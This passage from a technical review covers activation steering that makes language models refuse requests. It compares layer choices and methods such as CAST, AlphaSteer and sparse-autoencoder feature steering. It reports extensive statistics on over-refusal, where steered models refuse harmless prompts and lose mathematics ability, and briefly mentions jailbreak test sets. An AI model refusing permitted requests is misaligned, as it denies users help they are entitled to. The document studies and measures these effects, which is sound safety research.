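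Most of the vector's entries were also unnecessary. With only about 117 of the 3,072 entries kept, chosen by their influence on the output, Llama still refused 96.5% of harmless prompts. It refused 34% when the same number of entries were chosen by size, and 3.5% when they were chosen at random. This is a problem for sweeps that equalise the vector's length relative to the residual stream, because some of that length comes from large entries with little effect on refusal. If their share varies by layer, vectors of the same relative length will push the model towards refusal by different amounts.

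### Knowledge and safety vectors

The vectors in that case study all came from harmful requests. Son and colleagues built one vector from knowledge refusals and another from safety refusals, and steered at the layer where the two were most alike. That layer was between a quarter and halfway through the model, and the vectors' cosine similarity there was 0.70 to 0.79 in the six models they analysed. They did not choose the layer for its effect on refusals, and it may be a poor place to control which kind of refusal the model gives.

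They also split each vector, rescaled to length 1, into a part shared by both kinds of refusal and a remainder specific to one. The shared part lies along the line halfway between the two vectors. If their cosine similarity is $c$, the two parts have lengths

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

For $c = 0.745$, the value in the steered Llama model, these are 0.93 and 0.36. Most of each vector is shared, which fits the finding that either one could increase refusals on both sets of harmless questions.

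In the Llama and Qwen2.5 models, refusals rose almost steadily with steering strength up to the maximum of 20. They rose only slightly in Gemma, possibly because even the maximum strength was too weak for that model. Joad and colleagues, who also rescaled their vectors to length 1, used a strength of 100 in the standard version of Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 in Llama 3 8B, so a strength of 20 could be high for Llama but low for Gemma.

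To test whether the model's stated reason for refusing changed, Son and colleagues added only the specific remainders. The knowledge remainder made the model talk more about what it could not know, and the safety remainder made it talk more about safety. The result is promising, but the evidence is one matched pair of questions. The refusal counts can't add to this evidence because they are based on stock phrases such as "unfortunately", which fit either kind of refusal.

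One proposal is that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. Supporting evidence comes from measuring how far each layer's activations shifted along the part of the last-layer vector specific to knowledge refusals. The shift was near zero in most layers, but in the final layers it became positive for knowledge refusals and negative for safety refusals. In word scores computed from the final-layer vectors, the shared part favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the vectors separated "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy".

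The two kinds of refusal already differ in earlier layers, although the results support the view that the difference becomes much clearer late in the model. A probe trained to detect safety refusals classified knowledge refusals correctly 80–86% of the time, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals correctly 58–63% of the time, where chance is 50%. This gap appeared from the early layers onwards. The late divergence may look sharper than it is because the researchers did not correct the shifts for the growing length of the residual stream.

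### The same refusal rate for different reasons

The 11 vectors that Joad and colleagues built from different kinds of refused prompts suggest that, in at least some models, the reason the later layers supply for a refusal depends on which vector a researcher adds in the middle of the model, as well as on the prompt. The table shows six of these vectors. The second column is the share of harmless test prompts that Gemma 2 9B refused under steering. Without steering it refused 50%, because the researchers deliberately chose prompts that the model wrongly refused for half of the set. The other columns give the most common reason in 25 steered replies, as classified by a judge model.

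| Prompts behind the vector | Harmless prompts refused, Gemma | Main reason, Gemma 2 9B | Main reason, Llama 3 8B | Main reason, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | 97% | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Incomplete requests | 94% | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Questions with no definite answer | 93% | Inability (92%) | Safety (48%) | Inability (80%) |
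| Tasks the model cannot do | 97% | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Help with crimes | 100% | Safety (88%) | Safety (92%) | Safety (100%) |
| General safety prompts | 100% | Safety (100%) | Safety (80%) | Safety (100%) |

In Gemma, the vector from impossible tasks and the vector from criminal requests produced similar refusal rates, 97% and 100%, but the model gave different reasons for refusing. With the first vector, every reply in the sample cited the model's inability, while with the second, 88% cited safety or ethics.

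The vector had less control over the reason for refusal in Llama, where the main reason under three of the first four vectors appeared in fewer than half of the replies. The prompts may have contributed, because the judged replies were all to harmful requests that the models had refused before steering, and safety is the natural reason to refuse those. Joad and colleagues steered each model at a single layer, so another layer in Llama might also have given more control.

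A refusal rate counts both "I don't know" and "I won't" as refusals. For example, the annotator guide in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* gives the same label to replies that the assistant "will not" help and replies that it lacks the information. That is reasonable for a study of how refusals begin, but it can mislead someone choosing a layer for knowledge refusals. Suppose steering at layer A makes the model refuse 90% of prompts, but only a third of the refusals cite missing information. At layer B, it refuses 70%, and four fifths of the refusals cite missing information. Layer A gives the wanted reply to 30% of prompts and layer B to 56%, but someone comparing only refusal rates would choose layer A. LUNAR's layer score reduces this risk by penalising refusals on the wrong grounds.

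### Refusal style at different depths

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Using a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 42, they found 250 features associated with each kind of refusal. They then set each group of features to its usual values for that kind of prompt while the model read 50 ordinary questions.

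The harm features led to eight refusals and the self-reference features to seven. Random features led to none in 150 attempts, so the effect was specific, though small. The refusals again differed in style. When asked how to learn Spanish, the model described language learning as "potentially dangerous" under steering with the harm features. With the self-reference features, it replied that a language model can't personally learn anything.

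Adding the harm vector itself at layer 20, at strength 2, raised the rate of words and phrases about harm from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens on ten questions about the model. Random vectors of the same length gave at most 2.16. The model would have refused or deflected most of these questions anyway, and with the vector added it mostly still refused, but now said that an answer could hurt someone. Part of the rise reflects only a change in the wording of refusals, because the word list included "I cannot provide". The reverse experiment had a weaker effect, raising the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens on harmful requests.

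When Khindkar and Povarova weakened each kind of refusal at layers 9, 20 and 31, the self-reference features seemed to matter from layer 9 and the harm features only by layer 20. If that is right, a layer chosen with harmful prompts could be later than necessary for another kind of refusal. But they tested only three layers with at most 20 prompts of each kind, and the self-reference effect at layer 20 was within the margin of error. The leading harm features fit a gradual progression, from step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9 to apologies and safety warnings at layer 31.

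The later layers were a poor place to add the harm vector, even though refusal language is prominent there. The generated text broke down at lower strengths at layers 25, 28 and 31 than at layer 20, and at layer 31 a strength of 1.5 ruined every reply.

In a smaller sweep of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best layer for changing the style depended on steering strength. Without steering, the model used harm-related language at a rate of 1.72 per 100 tokens. At strength 0.5, the rate was highest at layer 16 (4.29, compared with 2.79 at layer 12). At strength 1, it was highest at layer 12 (6.37) and had fallen to 2.32 at layer 16. Of these studies, this sweep comes closest to measuring how the reason for refusing varies by layer, but it used prompts that the model tends to refuse even without steering. Nobody has yet measured at every layer both how often steering causes a refusal and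 what reason the model gives.

### Steering towards "I don't recognise this"

For refusals due to missing knowledge, a vector could instead act on the model's internal signal for whether it recognises the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity as one it can recall facts about. Steering with these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about known entities, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions also affected refusals in the chat model, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

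The entity directions also seem to cause refusal by a different route from the one Cheng and colleagues traced for safety vectors, where freezing the attention scores made little difference. Ferrando and colleagues found that the entity directions disrupt the attention of later heads that normally move an entity's attributes to the last token. If this kind of knowledge refusal depends on that disruption, the vector has to be added before those heads, even if a later layer gives the most safety refusals.

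This would be especially useful for unlearning, because the same intervention might cause a refusal and keep the private detail from reaching the last token. ASRU's vector towards unseen faces follows a similar idea, though refusals stayed rare. Galeone and colleagues' difference-in-means vector detected invented subjects perfectly, but steering with it led to more invented answers, which is another reason to test any such vector by steering.

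### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that this written reasoning can partly resist steering in one such model. Cheng and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B with its reasoning switched off, so their account of how the vector spreads does not cover written reasoning.

There is much less evidence on inducing refusal in reasoning models. Steering worked in Sarvam-30B, where Kompella and Mahajan added the vector at every step of generation, which would include any reasoning the model wrote. Adding the vector only during the final answer might have less effect, because the model would already have written its reasons for answering.

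Refusals may also be harder to count in these models. In replies to 50 harmful requests, Yang and colleagues found that phrase matching detected only 36% of the refusals, while a moderation model detected 84%. A layer sweep that relied on stock phrases could therefore miss most refusals.

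## What a high refusal rate can hide

A layer at which the steered model refuses everything gets the highest score, even if every refusal is counted correctly. Many sweeps count refusals of harmless prompts. This is a good test of whether steering works, but anyone who wants to use the steered model also needs to know how it responds to requests it should answer.

Joad and colleagues found that refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose together as they increased the steering strength. The gap between the two rates shows how selective a vector is. Their 11 vectors behaved differently at moderate strengths but almost identically at high ones, where both rates were near their maximum. A layer sweep at high strength could likewise hide differences between layers.

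### Checking the prompt before steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a check that decides whether to steer at all. Their method, CAST, uses a refusal vector $v$ and a second vector $c$, the condition vector, which helps to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. To get $c$, they average the activations over each prompt's tokens, for 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and take the direction in which these averages vary most. The steering step is

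$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the model gets either the full vector or nothing. Apart from a small nonlinear adjustment, the similarity simplifies to

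$$\frac{|c \cdot h|}{\|c\|\,\|h\|}$$

If $c$ is (1, 0) and $h$ is (3, 4), for example, it is 3/5, or 0.6.

The check runs once, while the model processes the prompt. If it flags the prompt as harmful, the method adds the refusal vector at every later step. The two vectors can act at different layers. In Hermes 2 Pro, a 32-layer model, the check is at layer 7 and the refusal vectors are added at layers 15 and 17 to 24. Lee and colleagues searched automatically for the layer and threshold that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, but chose the steering layers by hand. A layer where harmful prompts are easy to recognise can therefore be useful for the check even if it is a poor place to add the refusal vector.

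They tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage refused:

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
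| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

Qwen 1.5 32B is the clearest warning. Constant steering made it refuse 17 more harmful prompts and 388 more harmless ones.

The harmless prompts in this test came from Alpaca, as did those used to build the condition vector, so the low rates in the last column may not hold for other kinds of request. When Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied CAST to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in *AlphaSteer*, accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell to zero in all three models. In Llama, most of the mathematics prompts fell on the harmful side of the threshold. Llama still answered 90.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 92.4% without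 steering, so a standard test for over-refusal would have missed the problem. Lee and colleagues had not tuned a harmfulness check for any of these three models, and a better threshold might have helped.

### Strengthening a refusal feature

Steering can also damage a model without making it refuse. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a combination of 32 features chosen from 24,576. They looked for features that were active while the model refused a dangerous request, then held one of them at a high value for every token.

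The refusal columns below use test prompts published with the WildGuard moderation model, and the last two columns give accuracy on general knowledge and grade-school mathematics:

| Value of the feature | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
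| 12, only on prompts flagged as harmful | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark replies. Instead, the steered model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. Passing activations through the autoencoder without strengthening any feature barely changed the scores, so the autoencoder itself did not cause the drop. Strengthening a feature for philosophy also lowered scores substantially, so the effect isn't specific to refusal.

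In the last row, a separate classifier determines when to steer. This removes most of the side effects but lowers the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 10 percentage points, because the classifier misses some of them.

Holding refusal features at lower values did much less damage. Holding two of them at 4 cut the success rate of one automated attack from about 54% to 13% and lowered MMLU accuracy by only three points. However, the attack prompts had been optimised against the unsteered model, which made the defence easier.

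The choice of layer may have contributed to the losses. O'Brien and colleagues trained autoencoders at six depths and steered at layer 6 of 32 because its autoencoder had by far the lowest training error. Most steering sweeps get the best results at later layers, but O'Brien and colleagues did not compare side effects across layers.

In a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, again at layer 6, holding one feature at 2.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 76.5%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 3.1% to 7.9%, and on XSTest's harmless prompts they fell. But accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 78.9% to 38.9%. Someone who measured only refusals, even on both kinds of prompt, would have considered this a good setting.

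### A moderate gain with few extra refusals

*Always Refuse* (Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) describes Refusal Activation Steering, a method that had much smaller side effects on refusal. It adds a difference-in-means vector to Llama 3.1 8B during only the first few steps of the reply. The vector is computed from about 3,900 harmful and 3,900 harmless prompts.

They chose layer 20 because harmful and harmless activations formed the most clearly separated clusters there. They did not compare refusal rates between layers, and they searched only the last 40% of the model's layers. Layer 20 is about the earliest layer in that range, so an even earlier one might have separated the clusters better. The layers chosen in sweeps that steered this model were mostly 10 to 13, which the search excluded.

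After steering, the refusal rate on 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts rose from 45.1% to 68.6%. On 210 adversarial harmless prompts, it rose from 5.2% (11 prompts) to 7.1% (15 prompts), though the true rate on harmless prompts after steering could plausibly be from about 4% to 11%. Overall, the share of replies in which a classifier found harmful content fell from 51.9% to 31.3%.

The abstract reports an improvement of about 52% in the refusal rate. This is a relative increase, from 41.3% to 62.8% overall. The paper gives no scores for mathematics or general knowledge, so it does not show whether this steering causes the kind of loss that O'Brien and colleagues found.

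### A vector that nearly vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer builds the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts into the steering vector. Plain steering adds the same refusal vector $r$ to every activation. Sheng and colleagues instead multiply the activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and add the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

Here $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Let the columns of $H_b$ be activations from harmless prompts and those of $H_m$ activations from harmful ones. The matrix should satisfy

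$$\Delta H_b = 0, \qquad \Delta H_m \approx R$$

where every column of $R$ is a copy of $r$. The first condition makes the added vector zero on the harmless prompts, and the second makes it close to the refusal vector on the harmful ones.

To meet the first condition, every row of $\Delta$ must be at right angles to all the harmless activations. The set of vectors with this property is called the null space. Sheng and colleagues compute $\Delta$ in three steps:

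1. Find the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the harmless activations lies along its eigenvector.
2. Keep the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$, and form $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$. Multiplying an activation by $P$ keeps only the part along these little-used directions.
3. Fit a matrix $\tilde{\Delta}$ by regularised least squares so that $\tilde{\Delta} P H_m \approx R$, and set $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta} P$.

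About 14,000 harmless prompts may leave no direction completely unused, so the researchers typically treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. The added vector is then very small on harmless prompts, but not exactly zero.

Because all the columns of $R$ are the same, the solution has a simple form:

$$\Delta = r\,u^\top, \qquad \Delta h = (u \cdot h)\,r$$

AlphaSteer always adds the same refusal vector, at a strength that depends on the prompt, much as LUNAR's trained matrix does. AlphaSteer can still add part of the vector when a harmless prompt is unlike those used to build its matrix.

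They tested the method on seven kinds of jailbreak, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. "Plain vector" means adding $r$ to every prompt:

| Model | Method | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| | Plain vector | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| | CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
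| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsteered | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| | Plain vector | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| | CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unsteered | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| | Plain vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| | CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

The plain vector is the best method for every model if we count only refused jailbreaks. Its side effects differ between models, so refusals of harmless prompts and mathematical ability need to be measured separately. Llama refused nearly all the harmless prompts but kept much of its mathematical ability, while Qwen still answered most harmless prompts but could solve almost no mathematics problems.

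AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the safety gain with little visible loss. The mathematics scores come from only 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be noise. The harmless prompts used to build the matrix included mathematics prompts, but removing the mathematics prompts made little difference. Llama stayed at 84% on GSM8K, and Qwen fell from 95% to 91%. Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models or any model larger than 9 billion parameters.

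They steered at several middle layers, which they chose by how well the length of $\Delta h$ separated harmful from harmless prompts. They therefore took harmless prompts into account before counting refusals.

Later work builds on the idea of varying the strength. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) train a classifier at each steered layer and use its output, between 0 and 1, to scale the steering for each token. They report a better trade-off than CAST or AlphaSteer, but for reducing toxic text, not for inducing refusal. Their method can also skip layers where the classifier is inaccurate. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers only when the model's internal state already leans towards refusal, and adds a second vector that encourages safe alternatives. Steering towards refusal alone was the most effective at preventing harmful content but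 rarely offered a safe alternative, and a refusal rate doesn't measure whether a response offers one.

### Three rules for choosing a layer

Let $H(l)$ be the refusal rate on harmful prompts when steering at layer $l$, and $B(l)$ the refusal rate on harmless ones. The simplest rule is to choose the layer with the highest $H(l)$. A researcher can also set a cap and choose the highest $H(l)$ among the layers where $B(l)$, or the loss of accuracy on other tasks, stays below it. Raj used a cap on lost accuracy to choose the steering strength, and *PatchBench* (2026) describes choosing a strength that maximises refusals while limiting the loss of quality. The third rule maximises a weighted difference:

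$$H(l) - w\,B(l)$$

These rules can lead to three different layers, as in this invented example:

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Accuracy lost | Difference with $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 96% | 60% | 2 points | 36 |
| Layer B | 85% | 12% | 9 points | 73 |
| Layer C | 70% | 4% | 1 point | 66 |

Layer A has the highest refusal rate. Only layer C meets a 5% cap on refusals of harmless prompts, while layer B scores best on the weighted difference. Adding a 3-point cap on lost accuracy would rule out layer B, but that cap alone would still allow layer A.

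The weight should depend on how the model will be used. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of all requests is harmful, that answering a harmful request costs $c_h$, and that refusing a harmless one costs $c_b$. The expected cost per request is

$$\pi c_h (1 - H) + (1 - \pi) c_b B$$

and minimising it is the same as maximising $H - wB$ with

$$w = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_b}{\pi\,c_h}$$

If 1% of requests are harmful and answering one is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, $w$ is 0.99. In the example, layer A is best when $w$ is below about 0.23, layer B is best up to about 1.88, and layer C is best above that. The hard part of choosing a layer this way is agreeing on how bad each kind of error is.

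A cap avoids that calculation but can be unreliable in small samples. With 32 harmless prompts, a 5% cap allows only one refusal. Layer C, whose true refusal rate is 4%, would exceed the cap by chance about 37% of the time.

In real data from O'Brien and colleagues' search for a refusal feature, different selection criteria also led to different choices, though among features rather than layers. They tried 52 features at the same value on 250 prompts. The feature with the most refusals, which they used in their main experiments, made the model refuse 97% of harmful prompts and 65% of harmless ones. Another feature had the widest gap between the two rates, at 84% and 18%. With a 10% cap on harmless refusals, the best feature gave rates of 60% and 9%, close to the unsteered model's 58% and 6%. Raising the cap to 15% would have allowed a feature with rates of 71% and 14%.

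The candidates should also include the unsteered model. Its gap was 52 points, compared with 32 for the feature with the most refusals, so when $w = 1$, steering with that feature is worse than not steering.

Part of the difference between the two leading features came from steering both at the same strength, as can also happen in a layer sweep at a fixed strength. At a strength of 12, the model scored 57.5% on MMLU with the feature that had the widest gap and 36.0% with the stronger feature. Lowering the stronger feature to 10 raised the score to 58.6%, and the model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts than it did with the other feature.

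O'Brien and colleagues also compared selection rules for another method, which makes chosen attention heads focus more on a safety instruction. Choosing 64 heads by safety alone raised refusals of harmful prompts from 69.5% to 91.6%, and choosing them by the difference between general performance and toxicity raised refusals to 90.6%. First filtering out heads with more than a small effect on general performance avoided most of the side effects, but refusals then rose only to 70.8%.

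### When a later stage can repair over-refusal

The best argument for the simplest rule is that steering may be only the first step. If later training teaches the model which requests to answer, as reinforcement learning does in ASRU, steering at the chosen layer only has to produce refusals.

This defence requires the steered model to still answer some harmless prompts, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces. A group of eight rollouts has a 98% chance of containing at least one answer if the model refuses 60% of the time, but only a 15% chance if it refuses 98% of the time. Training on written example answers would avoid this limit. With either method, the examples need to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or the model may learn to answer only requests that are obviously harmless.

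Over-refusal is also easier to repair than lost ability. The wrong answers O'Brien and colleagues found on GSM8K contained no refusals, so rewarding the model for answering would not correct them. Someone would have to reward correct mathematics, and perhaps many other skills, without knowing in advance which skills steering had damaged.

A check before steering can also do the repair, without further training. Suppose that the check wrongly flags a share $q$ of harmless prompts, and that the unsteered model refuses a share $B_0$ of them. If the flagged prompts are otherwise typical, the overall refusal rate on harmless prompts is

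$$(1 - q)B_0 + qB$$

When $q$ is 2% and $B_0$ is 1%, this is about 2.2% for layer A in the invented example and 1.1% for layer C. Layer A's large disadvantage shrinks to about one percentage point, and it still refuses far more of the harmful prompts that the check catches, so choosing the layer with the most refusals becomes reasonable. But $q$ can be close to 1 for a whole subject, as it was for mathematics when Sheng and colleagues applied CAST to Llama. Someone who asks only mathematics questions would get the steered model almost every time.
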